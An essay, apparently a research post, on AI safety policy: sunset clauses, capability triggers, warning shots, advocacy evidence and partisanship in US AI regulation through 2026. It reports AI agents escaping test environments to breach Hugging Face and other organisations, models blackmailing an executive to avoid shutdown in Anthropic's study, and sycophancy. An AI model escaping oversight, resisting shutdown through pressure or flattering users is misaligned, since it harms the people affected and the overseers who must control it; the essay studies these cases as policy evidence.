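A sunset clause can also end a rule that people still need. In the example, a clause that cut L from 0.5 to 0 would reduce the loss by 2.8. But losing the rule when the risk is real would add 52 to it, so an 18% chance of this would cancel out the reduction. Congress let the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons expire after ten years, although President Bush had said he would sign a renewal. A sunset clause for AI therefore suits people who fear bad rules more than missing ones, unless the law makes renewal easy.

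Lawmakers can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when a model shows a certain capability, such as being able to attack a power grid without human help. This is a legal version of the if-then commitments that *Transformer* recommended. Companies pay very little if no model reaches the trigger, and the government doesn't have to start negotiating a bill if one does. A good trigger therefore lowers both q and the cost of being wrong.

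Bengio and colleagues found no reliable way to set the threshold. A developer that runs its own tests also has a reason to prefer a result just below the threshold. Computing power is easier to measure, but Newsom's complaint about smaller models applies to a threshold based on it.

A trigger could instead depend on how a company uses its models. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, in late 2026 to require disclosures and audits from companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Regulators may find such use easier to check than a model's abilities, though they would still need access to the company's records.

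Governments can also act in stages. Hanemann noted that some of his conclusions change if a landowner can develop part of a site instead of all or none of it. For AI, the equivalent is to require disclosure now and leave restrictions for later. This is close to Ball's position on SB 53, although he thinks its computing threshold will become outdated.

### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people would rather wait for a warning shot, an incident short of catastrophe that shows that a risk is real. They expect it to provide the evidence and political will that are missing today.

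Aviation is the most encouraging precedent. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration. Investigators have since studied many crashes, and regulators and manufacturers have used the findings to make flying very safe.

The usual example of a warning shot in nuclear power is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to *What is a "warning shot"?*, it was a turning point in how Americans saw nuclear risk. Later that year, the industry set up its own body to inspect power stations.

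Nuclear power also shows how hard it can be to reverse a political reaction to an accident. American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island can't explain the whole gap, because rising costs and weak demand had already reduced orders. But people who fear lock-in have reason to worry about laws that frightened politicians write in a hurry, and a planned rule adopted earlier may be easier to keep sensible.

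The comparison with aviation has two weaknesses. First, no single crash can destroy the industry, let alone humanity, so there is always time to fix the next aircraft, whereas the first serious loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to respond. Second, crash investigators can usually find out what went wrong, but If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* argues that AI developers can't. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without discovering its exact cause. The page's example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases involving psychosis and suicide.

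This second objection is slightly overstated. Investigators may not understand why an AI agent formed a plan, but they can establish how it escaped from a test and which safeguards failed, and that is enough to improve the safeguards.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, has a different objection. She argues that an incident moves only people who are prepared for it, meaning that they already believe such an event would be a sign of danger, can recognise it quickly, and know what to do next.

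Elmore imagines a hospital AI that decides intensive care patients would be better off dead. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, most people have moved on, and some of those still listening don't believe the explanation. She says ChatGPT was a warning shot for her, and led her to leave her job, because she had spent years thinking about what it would mean for a computer to use language so well.

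Her argument supports spending more on public campaigns, which her organisation runs. It is also hard to test, because she can blame any disappointing reaction on poor preparation. But it has some independent support. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, the sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. They said they would raise it to only 1% if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Waiting for that discovery would therefore probably not unite everyone.

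An organisation can prepare without campaigning constantly. Political scientists have long studied "focusing events", which briefly make lawmakers pay attention to a problem. An organisation that expects one might draft bills, get to know officials and save its boldest demands until it happens. Elmore thinks people still need to do the slow work of persuasion first. Both approaches require money before the event.

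### What happened in 2026

Two developments in 2026 offer a rough test of these ideas. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. This warning about the model's capability was based largely on the developer's own tests and did not require an attack to happen first.

The government's most forceful response came after Anthropic had released two successors. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 was a more restricted version with some safeguards removed. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the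 order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order shows that officials can act fast under existing law. It is harder to judge whether they acted sensibly. They were apparently concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but their letter gave few details, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would practically halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a public rule with a stated threshold would have let outsiders check its complaint.

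Segerie thought that Fable 5 had opened a brief window of attention, but that policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. The order fits his description, since it addressed foreign access and cyberattacks but not loss of control.

The July breach of Hugging Face was a more direct warning about control, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment to carry it out. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had also escaped from tests and gained unauthorised access to other organisations. None of these incidents showed that the agents could resist being stopped for good.

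Politicians noticed the breaches. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that on 23 July House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety. Its co-chair George Whitesides cited the breaches as evidence that Congress needed to act, according to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.

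A bipartisan group of senators began negotiating a safety bill in September. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people familiar with the talks, the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. If they were right, a worried insider's resignation influenced these senators more than the breach did.

November's elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, so many of them may have cared more about the centres than about rogue AI agents.

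By early December, Congress still hadn't agreed on what a safety law should contain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists proposals for federal standards, independent evaluations, incident reports and kill switches, as well as a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence permanently. Lawmakers also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws. The main agreement between the White House and the companies, signed in September, relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external audits.

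Five months is a short time for Congress, so it is too early to say that the warning failed. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, though she credited public engagement and new state laws. Still, the response fits Elmore's argument fairly well, since many politicians saw the breach as a sign of danger but had not agreed on what to do next. A plan to wait for a warning shot should also allow for the months or years of negotiation that follow it.

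The US government acted faster on chips. On 29 October a scandal broke over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. Lau and colleagues report that by 23 November the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist and issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers could borrow wording from at least four existing bills, and export controls were already in place, so officials only had to tighten them.

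## Does advocacy change AI policy?

Congress could move quickly on chip exports in November partly because people had already drafted several bills. Advocates hope to help in this way, but it is hard to show how often they succeed. AI campaigns are recent and few, so much of the best evidence on lobbying comes from other fields.

### What lobbying achieves in other fields

For their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked a sample of Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, many of which never made the news. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed every issue for about four years. Policy didn't change at all on roughly 60% of the issues, but when it did change, it usually changed a lot.

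The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, whereas the side with more allies among senior officials won about 78% of the time. Baumgartner and colleagues don't conclude that money is useless, because they think wealthy interests had mostly got the policies they wanted before the study began. On their account, the lobbyists were arguing about changes to policies that already suited the rich. Rich and poor groups also often ended up on the same side.

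This is somewhat encouraging for a small AI safety group, which may be able to win over a committee chair without outspending Nvidia. But such a group is usually asking for a new law, and most attempts to change policy fail. Blocking a bill it dislikes should be easier. Senior officials may also prefer to join a side that already looks likely to win, so their support may be partly a result of success.

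Even rich companies have little effect on any one bill. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang studied the energy industry's lobbying on federal energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Kang modeled how supporters and opponents of each policy choose how much to spend, and estimated how much their spending changed the chance that the policy became law. The effect was statistically significant but very small. Lobbying still earned an average return of over 130%, because energy policies are worth so much to the companies. For example, if a policy is worth $1 billion to a company, and $1 million of lobbying makes it 0.23 percentage points more likely to pass, the company gains $2.3 million on average.

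A safety group could make the same argument for a law that might prevent a catastrophe. It would still have to expect to fail most of the time, and winning wouldn't bring in money for the next campaign.

These studies can't fully separate the effect of lobbying from lobbyists' choice of targets, a problem that de Figueiredo and Richter discuss in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (2014). Lobbyists will look more effective than they are if they concentrate on bills that would have passed anyway, and less effective if they take on bills with almost no chance of passing.

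Some researchers have measured the effect of lobbying by choosing at random which legislators to contact. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan found that an email campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill made New Hampshire legislators about 20 percentage points more likely to support it. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole found that phone calls from constituents raised Michigan legislators' support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 points. But in *The Limits of Lobbying* (2024), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer found no detectable effect in four experiments in two state legislatures.

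The bills in the two successful experiments were simple, and few legislators needed to hear why smoking or bullying was harmful. AI safety lobbyists often have to explain the danger before they can ask for anything. They may also have trouble getting a meeting with someone senior. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a campaign group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed that the attendees were political donors.

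### What changes people's minds

Segerie argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that advocates have to repeat themselves because one conversation rarely changes anybody's mind. He relies partly on research into doorstep campaigning. Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced hostility by roughly 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median opinion to about the 53rd percentile, and the effect lasted at least four months. The effect depended on canvassers listening without judgement and swapping personal stories with voters, and arguments alone had no detectable effect.

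Segerie infers that a half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing by itself. This may be too pessimistic, because most voters have held views on immigration for years, while many officials, according to Segerie, have never thought seriously about loss of control and so have no settled opinion. On the other hand, the canvassers only wanted to change how voters felt, whereas an official who accepts an advocate's whole argument may still not act on it because other work is more urgent.

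Campaigners who want public pressure need people to act as well as agree. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 people to test which of 11 arguments about AI's harms made people most willing to act. In Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, the group reports that AI's environmental impact did this most and human extinction least. A technology founder's essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, gives scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction.

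The top score of exactly 100 suggests the scale compares each argument with the best one. If so, the extinction argument's 14 means it did much worse than the environmental harm argument, but doesn't measure how many people it persuaded. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing takes only a few seconds. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But the trial randomly assigned arguments, not emotions, so people already inclined to act may simply have been angrier.

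*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that existential risk did worst, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. In Social Change Lab's trial, messages about job losses had only middling results, even though people often mention job losses first when asked what worries them about AI.

Survey experiments can also mislead campaigners about what will work outside the survey, as Social Change Lab acknowledged in its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports that people said gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions worked better in a trial on 350,000 people. Another study tested 17 kinds of climate message on 31,324 Americans and found positive messages more effective, according to The Stanford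 Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). AI campaigners therefore have conflicting evidence about which tone to use.

People's actions, at least, fit the general pattern. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. Seattle's council received over 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centres. Hunger strikers outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025 got plenty of press coverage, but neither company responded (Morgan 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*).

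Data centre campaigners have a clear target, because residents can vote out the officials who grant planning permission. But no town council can stop a company from training a dangerous model somewhere else. In the essay, the founder hopes that campaigns about nearby harms will lead to testing, incident reporting and oversight that also help with catastrophic risk, but concedes that this is the least proven part of the argument.

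Public opinion alone may not be enough to change policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page compared almost 1,800 proposed policy changes with what different groups wanted. Average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did, while organised interests had a substantial one. The founder replies that money decides disputes that get little public attention, while votes decide those that get a lot. That is plausible, and local disputes over data centres support it, but AI safety has not yet been the subject of a national dispute that drew wide attention.

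### Meetings and public statements

CAIP, Green-Lowe's former organisation, put most of its effort into talking to congressional staff. In two years, it held over 406 meetings with them and eight briefings that more than 150 staffers attended. Three offices accepted its edits to bills they were drafting. The edits gave a safety office more powers, protected safety officials' financial independence and gave certain agencies new authority. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in press releases.

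The edits are the best evidence that CAIP had some influence, because it proposed changes to the text and the offices made them. CAIP had one edit accepted for every 135 meetings, though many of the meetings had other purposes. But an edit changes policy only if the bill passes, and Congress passes only a few percent of the bills its members introduce. The endorsements are weaker evidence, since the offices had already decided to write those bills. CAIP's staff didn't claim to know how much they had achieved. They thought their relationships with congressional offices would have produced results later, but CAIP closed before anyone could find out.

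ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain, asks legislators to support its position publicly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that three ControlAI staff persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures. They did this by talking about extinction, which suggests that the message that works worst on the public can still persuade politicians in private meetings. Segerie reports that Samuel Buteau, working alone for ControlAI in Canada, formed a cross-party group of MPs who signed ControlAI's statement. A series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

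The signatures are easy to link to ControlAI because the legislators were responding to its request. Some were probably worried about AI already, but few would have issued the same statement at the same time without being asked. The effect on policy is much less clear. A hundred people are about 7% of the members of Britain's two houses of Parliament, and the government's promised AI bill has stalled. Hearings can lead to legislation, but they can also let politicians look concerned without doing anything.

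The AI Policy Network, which lobbies in Washington, tracks members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). It had counted 39 by mid-2026. Segerie puts the number at 40, or about 7% of Congress, up from a handful in early 2023, and says it doubles roughly every 5.5 months. It can't have doubled that fast for the whole period, because even a count that started at one would have passed 100 by mid-2026. Growing from five members to 40 in that time would mean doubling about every 14 months, although recent growth may have been faster.

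Some of these members spoke after hearing from the AI Policy Network. Its president of government affairs, Mark Beall, testified at a House hearing in June 2025. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda, who cited his testimony when asking whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of an advanced system. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Representative Min's office, reports that Beall also spoke at a roundtable where Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Another panellist at the roundtable told members that he didn't think AI would kill them.

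These exchanges are fairly direct evidence that an advocate can get members of Congress to talk about a risk. They also mean the AI Policy Network is partly measuring the results of its own lobbying, and it has an interest in reporting growth.

Members of Congress who talk about AGI don't necessarily support regulating it. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a separate count, identified roughly 20 members who take AGI seriously. Two of them, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, don't discuss existential risk and worry only about losing an AI race to China. A lobbyist who convinces a member like them that AGI is close may gain a vote for faster development.

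Legislators who want strict rules can rarely do much alone. Segerie counts about three who push for safety despite some disadvantage to themselves. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose banning superintelligence, but any senator can announce a bill without support from colleagues.

### Laws won and blocked

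Advocates have a stronger claim to have influenced state law. According to 80,000 Hours, Encode and the Secure AI Project helped get California's SB 1047 through the legislature in 2024, and much of their coalition stayed together after Governor Newsom vetoed it. Senator Wiener's office and the groups that co-sponsored SB 53 started work on that bill almost immediately. The co-sponsors did more than express support, since an outside sponsor in California may help write a bill, find witnesses and negotiate amendments.

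They also accepted a weaker bill, without mandatory audits, to keep it from failing. Developers argued over definitions until the final hours. The governor's office largely stayed out until August 2025, when it stepped in to broker the final terms.

Even without these advocacy groups, Wiener would probably have tried again to pass an AI bill. He had already fought for one, and Newsom's expert panel had given him a template and political cover. Anthropic's endorsement in September must have helped too, since it undermined the claim that no leading developer could accept the law. The advocates may have gotten SB 53 passed in 2025 instead of a year or two later, or kept its final text from being weaker, but nobody can say which.

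The Secure AI Project also played a leading role in New York's RAISE Act, according to 80,000 Hours. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite gave the industry much of what it wanted and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. California's example probably shaped the result more than any lobbyist in New York did, so the people who worked on SB 53 may have influenced two laws.

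Advocates won their most lopsided victory defending state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The Senate was less united than the vote made it look. Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. He had agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she abandoned it the day before the vote, complaining that it could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to the moratorium.

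AI safety groups belonged to the winning coalition, but Blackburn didn't mention catastrophic risk in her explanation. Child safety campaigners, Nashville's musicians and governors who wanted to protect their own powers might well have won without the AI safety groups. The coalition also had the easier task of keeping things as they were. Even so, its win was only temporary, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

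Advocates have helped pass one federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. 80,000 Hours credits Encode with helping to pass it. The campaign had sympathetic victims, little open opposition and the support of Melania Trump, and the House passed the bill 409 to 2. Campaigners against catastrophic risk have none of these advantages and have yet to win a comparable federal law.

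### The problem of credit

Several groups worked on each of these bills, and 80,000 Hours warns that they may all claim part of the credit. Most accounts of what they achieved come from the groups themselves or their sympathisers. Failed campaigns usually attract less attention, so a list of well-known cases will make advocacy look more successful than it is.

Outside events also make it hard to isolate the effect of advocacy. LaCasse links Congress's interest in AI safety in 2026 to that summer's cyber incidents, which happened while safety groups were lobbying harder than ever. Segerie, who makes his living from advocacy, thinks Anthropic's Mythos model and the company's later meeting with the White House may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all civil society groups combined.

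A recent lawsuit shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of advocacy from other causes. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that Public Citizen and three other groups have asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing new AI models. Their complaint cites the recent loss-of-control incidents and warnings from the companies' own executives and staff. If the judge agrees, the incidents, the warnings and the decision to sue will all have been necessary, so there will be no sensible way to divide the credit among them.

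Opposition can also make an advocate's influence hard to see. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes the agenda of Leading the Future, a $125 million political fund, as anti-regulation. A safety group that stops such a fund from weakening a bill has affected policy, but observers see only an unchanged bill.

Advocates could learn more about their influence. ControlAI, for instance, could choose at random which legislators to approach first, then compare their public statements with those of legislators it has not yet approached. This would measure its effect on statements, but not on laws. The best available way to assess influence on laws is to trace changes in a bill's text. A group's claim to have shaped a bill is hard to dismiss if it can produce a dated draft with a clause that appears in no earlier version, and staff confirm where the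 clause came from. CAIP's edits come closest to meeting this standard, but few outsiders have seen the drafts.

### Which papers changed a policy?

The evidence that governance research changes policy looks no stronger than the evidence for advocacy. A paper can have thousands of readers without changing a rule, and officials who use one rarely explain how much it influenced their decisions.

One candidate is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic's researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, and it knew of no such case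 in real use.

Segerie now uses the study in all his presentations to policymakers because he thinks it is the best demonstration that advanced models could be dangerously misaligned. thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* reports that Representative Neal Dunn asked about an Anthropic paper on Claude at the June 2025 hearing. Dunn may have meant this study, which had come out five days earlier, or the May report on Claude Opus 4, which described similar behaviour. Either way, the research changed what people discussed at the hearing. Nobody has connected it to a particular clause in a law, so its known influence on policy is about the same as that of ControlAI's signatures. It is also technical research, so governance researchers can't take credit for it.

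American chip export controls make a better case for governance research. From 2019, Saif Khan, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote papers on how the United States and its allies could keep their lead in advanced chips, partly by restricting sales of the equipment for making them. He later worked on technology policy at the White House. In October 2022, the government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But rivalry with China was already pushing officials toward such restrictions, and Khan may have had more influence as an official than through his papers.

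Safety frameworks took a longer route into law. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop company safety policies built on if-then commitments. Anthropic adopted one that September. At a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies, and SB 53 later required large developers to publish theirs. Researchers supplied the law's central idea, but they also talked directly to companies and governments about it, and Encode and the Secure AI Project still had to help get the law passed.

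The expert study that Newsom commissioned influenced SB 53 more directly, and 80,000 Hours treats it as the bill's template. The study had an advantage over most research because a governor had asked for it and needed a law he could sign. Without that demand, its recommendations could easily have gone unread.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials in which American cities had tested changes to their letters and other messages to residents. The cities kept the improved versions only 27% of the time, and stronger results made little difference to whether they did. They were much more likely to adopt a change to a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one. These were cheap, uncontroversial measures that the cities had tested themselves, so researchers who recommend costly rules for a powerful industry should expect a lower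 adoption rate.

Telling officials about good research can change policy. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told a random selection of mayors from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. This took no new research on reminder letters, since many mayors hadn't heard of the existing studies.

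No one has run a comparable experiment on AI policy, or compared what a dollar achieves in AI governance research with what it achieves in advocacy. Advocates can more easily point to meetings, signatures and edits, but that may only mean their results are easier to count. Researchers have supplied some of the main ideas in current AI policy, usually with help from officials or campaigners who wanted to use them. The Brazilian result gives some support to Segerie and Green-Lowe where a sound proposal already exists and officials don't know about it. A proposal for reporting AI incidents fits that description fairly well. Advocates can persuade officials to worry about loss of control in much more capable systems, but they don't yet have a policy comparable to the reminder letter to offer them.

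## Does advocacy make AI policy partisan?

Some funders hold back from advocacy because they fear that a careless campaign will make AI a partisan issue. This fear conflates politicisation with partisan polarisation. Politicisation means that an issue becomes openly contested in politics, so candidates campaign on it and voters notice. Partisan polarisation means that the views of different parties' supporters move further apart.

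An issue can become political without dividing the parties. American politicians have argued about children's safety online for years, yet in 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3. The House didn't vote on it that year, so agreement between the parties doesn't guarantee a law.

Advocates probably need some politicisation, because companies with good lobbyists tend to win disputes that nobody else is watching. Polarisation is a much bigger problem for them, at least in Washington. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but they can't pass an AI law over President Trump's objection without a lot of Republican votes. Polarisation is a much smaller problem for advocates in states like California and New York, where Democrats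 hold large majorities.

### How a campaign could divide the parties

The most obvious danger is that a policy becomes associated with one party's government. If advocates persuade a Democratic administration to adopt their policy, Republicans may come to see it as a Democratic policy and promise to repeal it, even if they had no strong view of it before.

Party leaders can also divide voters. Few people have studied AI policy, so many follow politicians they trust or react against those they dislike. An advocate who wins over a famous senator gets more attention for the cause but may put off the other party's voters.

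Successful campaigns also provoke opponents. Leading the Future, the industry's main election fund, appeared in 2025, when several states were debating AI laws. By June 2026 it had opposed only one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Opposition like this polarises an issue if it works mainly through one party.

Election money could have a similar effect. Candidates who accept a group's help become identified with its position, and if most of those candidates belong to one party, the party becomes identified with that position too.

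These explanations imply different timing. If working with President Biden made AI policy partisan, Republicans should have turned against safety rules soon after he acted in 2023. If voters follow their leaders, their opinions should have changed after the leaders took sides. If counter-mobilisation or money was the cause, the parties should have moved apart as the two sides began to spend.

### Biden's executive order

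Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies training very large models (using more than 10²⁶ computing operations) to report the training to the government and share their safety test results. It also directed agencies to deal with discrimination, privacy and the effects on workers. Soon afterwards, the administration announced an AI Safety Institute to test models.

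The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

One reader of Green-Lowe's sequence blamed the advocates' strategy of offering technocratic solutions to the people in power. The administration had started to carry out some of these solutions, and the reader thought that alone was enough to create lasting Republican opposition on an issue that had been fairly neutral.

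Green-Lowe mostly disagreed. He attributed Republican opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. The Republican staffers he met in 2025 were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position and weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. Another reader thought Republicans opposed Biden's policies only weakly, and pointed to Republican interest in protecting AI whistleblowers.

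The reader who blamed the order was right that Republicans had been open to regulation. Support for regulating AI among Republican local officials rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. In early September 2023, several weeks before the order, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing system for advanced models.

But later events fit Green-Lowe's explanation better. Trump revoked the AI order along with 77 other Biden measures, so its repeal is poor evidence of any special hostility to AI safety. His administration dropped Biden's reporting requirements, renamed the AI Safety Institute and changed its mission, but the institute kept doing some of the model testing. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that in August 2026 the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced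 models before their release.

Individual Republicans don't seem permanently put off either. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in September 2026. That month Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate push to block state AI laws a year earlier, supported work on a bill against catastrophic risks and called the danger "scary stuff", according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

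The order may still have made Republicans slower to accept compulsory rules in 2024 and 2025, though this can't be tested. If it did, that mainly shows the risk of working through a single administration, which both researchers and campaigners do. RAND, for example, advised officials on the order. Funding more research and less public campaigning wouldn't have prevented this kind of association with one party.

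Green-Lowe also criticises the order for achieving too little to justify the risk. A company could have reported that its model seemed dangerous and then released it anyway. He thinks the country needed further laws, and that going around Congress made those laws harder to pass. The reader replied that having to report bad test results gives a company a strong reason to improve them, and that the order made government interest in model training seem more normal.

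### Sponsors from both parties

To keep AI policy from becoming partisan, Green-Lowe proposes that advocates endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. Executive orders don't have sponsors, but he suggests that before endorsing one, advocates could at least find some Republicans willing to support its contents publicly.

Several of the main federal proposals of 2026 would pass. The table shows the politicians that WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links to each.

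| Proposal | Democrats and independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, with audits and a power to suspend dangerous development | Lori Trahan | Jay Obernolte |
| AI Kill Switch Act, requiring developers to be able to shut systems down | Ted Lieu | Nathaniel Moran |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, with standards for tracking and controlling AI agents | Josh Gottheimer | Mike Lawler |
| Revived Senate AI safety bill | Amy Klobuchar | John Thune, Ted Cruz |
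| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | None |

Proposals for audits, standards and shutdown powers had support from both parties, while the ban had support only from the left. That may be because the ban is much more drastic, or because Sanders proposed it. Either way, an advocate who followed Green-Lowe's rule could have supported several bills but would have had to stay out of the campaign for the ban.

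The rule also gives the more reluctant party a veto, and that party may want concessions in return for its support. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* describes a House bill with one sponsor from each party that would set some national safety guidelines but stop states from regulating AI developers. Someone who thinks state laws are the best protection available might reasonably prefer no federal bill to that one.

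### What voters think

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) has the most useful series of polls, because Pew asked Americans the same question each year: whether they felt more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, with independents grouped with the party they lean towards.

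| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | Democrats by 7 |

Republicans were the party more worried about AI until 2024. Between 2023 and 2026, the balance swung 20 points towards the Democrats. Pew's 2023 survey came a few months before Biden's executive order on AI, and its 2024 survey about ten months after. Only four points of the swing happened between those two surveys. The other 16 came later, after Trump had won the election and technology executives had moved closer to him.

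People with strong political views account for most of the change. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties barely moved. This pattern fits the idea that committed supporters were following their leaders, though Pew's figures can't prove it. Overall concern was no higher in 2026 than in 2023, so advocates had gained about as many potential supporters among Democrats as they had lost among Republicans.

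*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024, updated 2026) reports on a survey that has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." By the end of May 2026 it had 8,551 responses. Republicans' average support first rose above Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and stayed higher. Jones suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party is in government.

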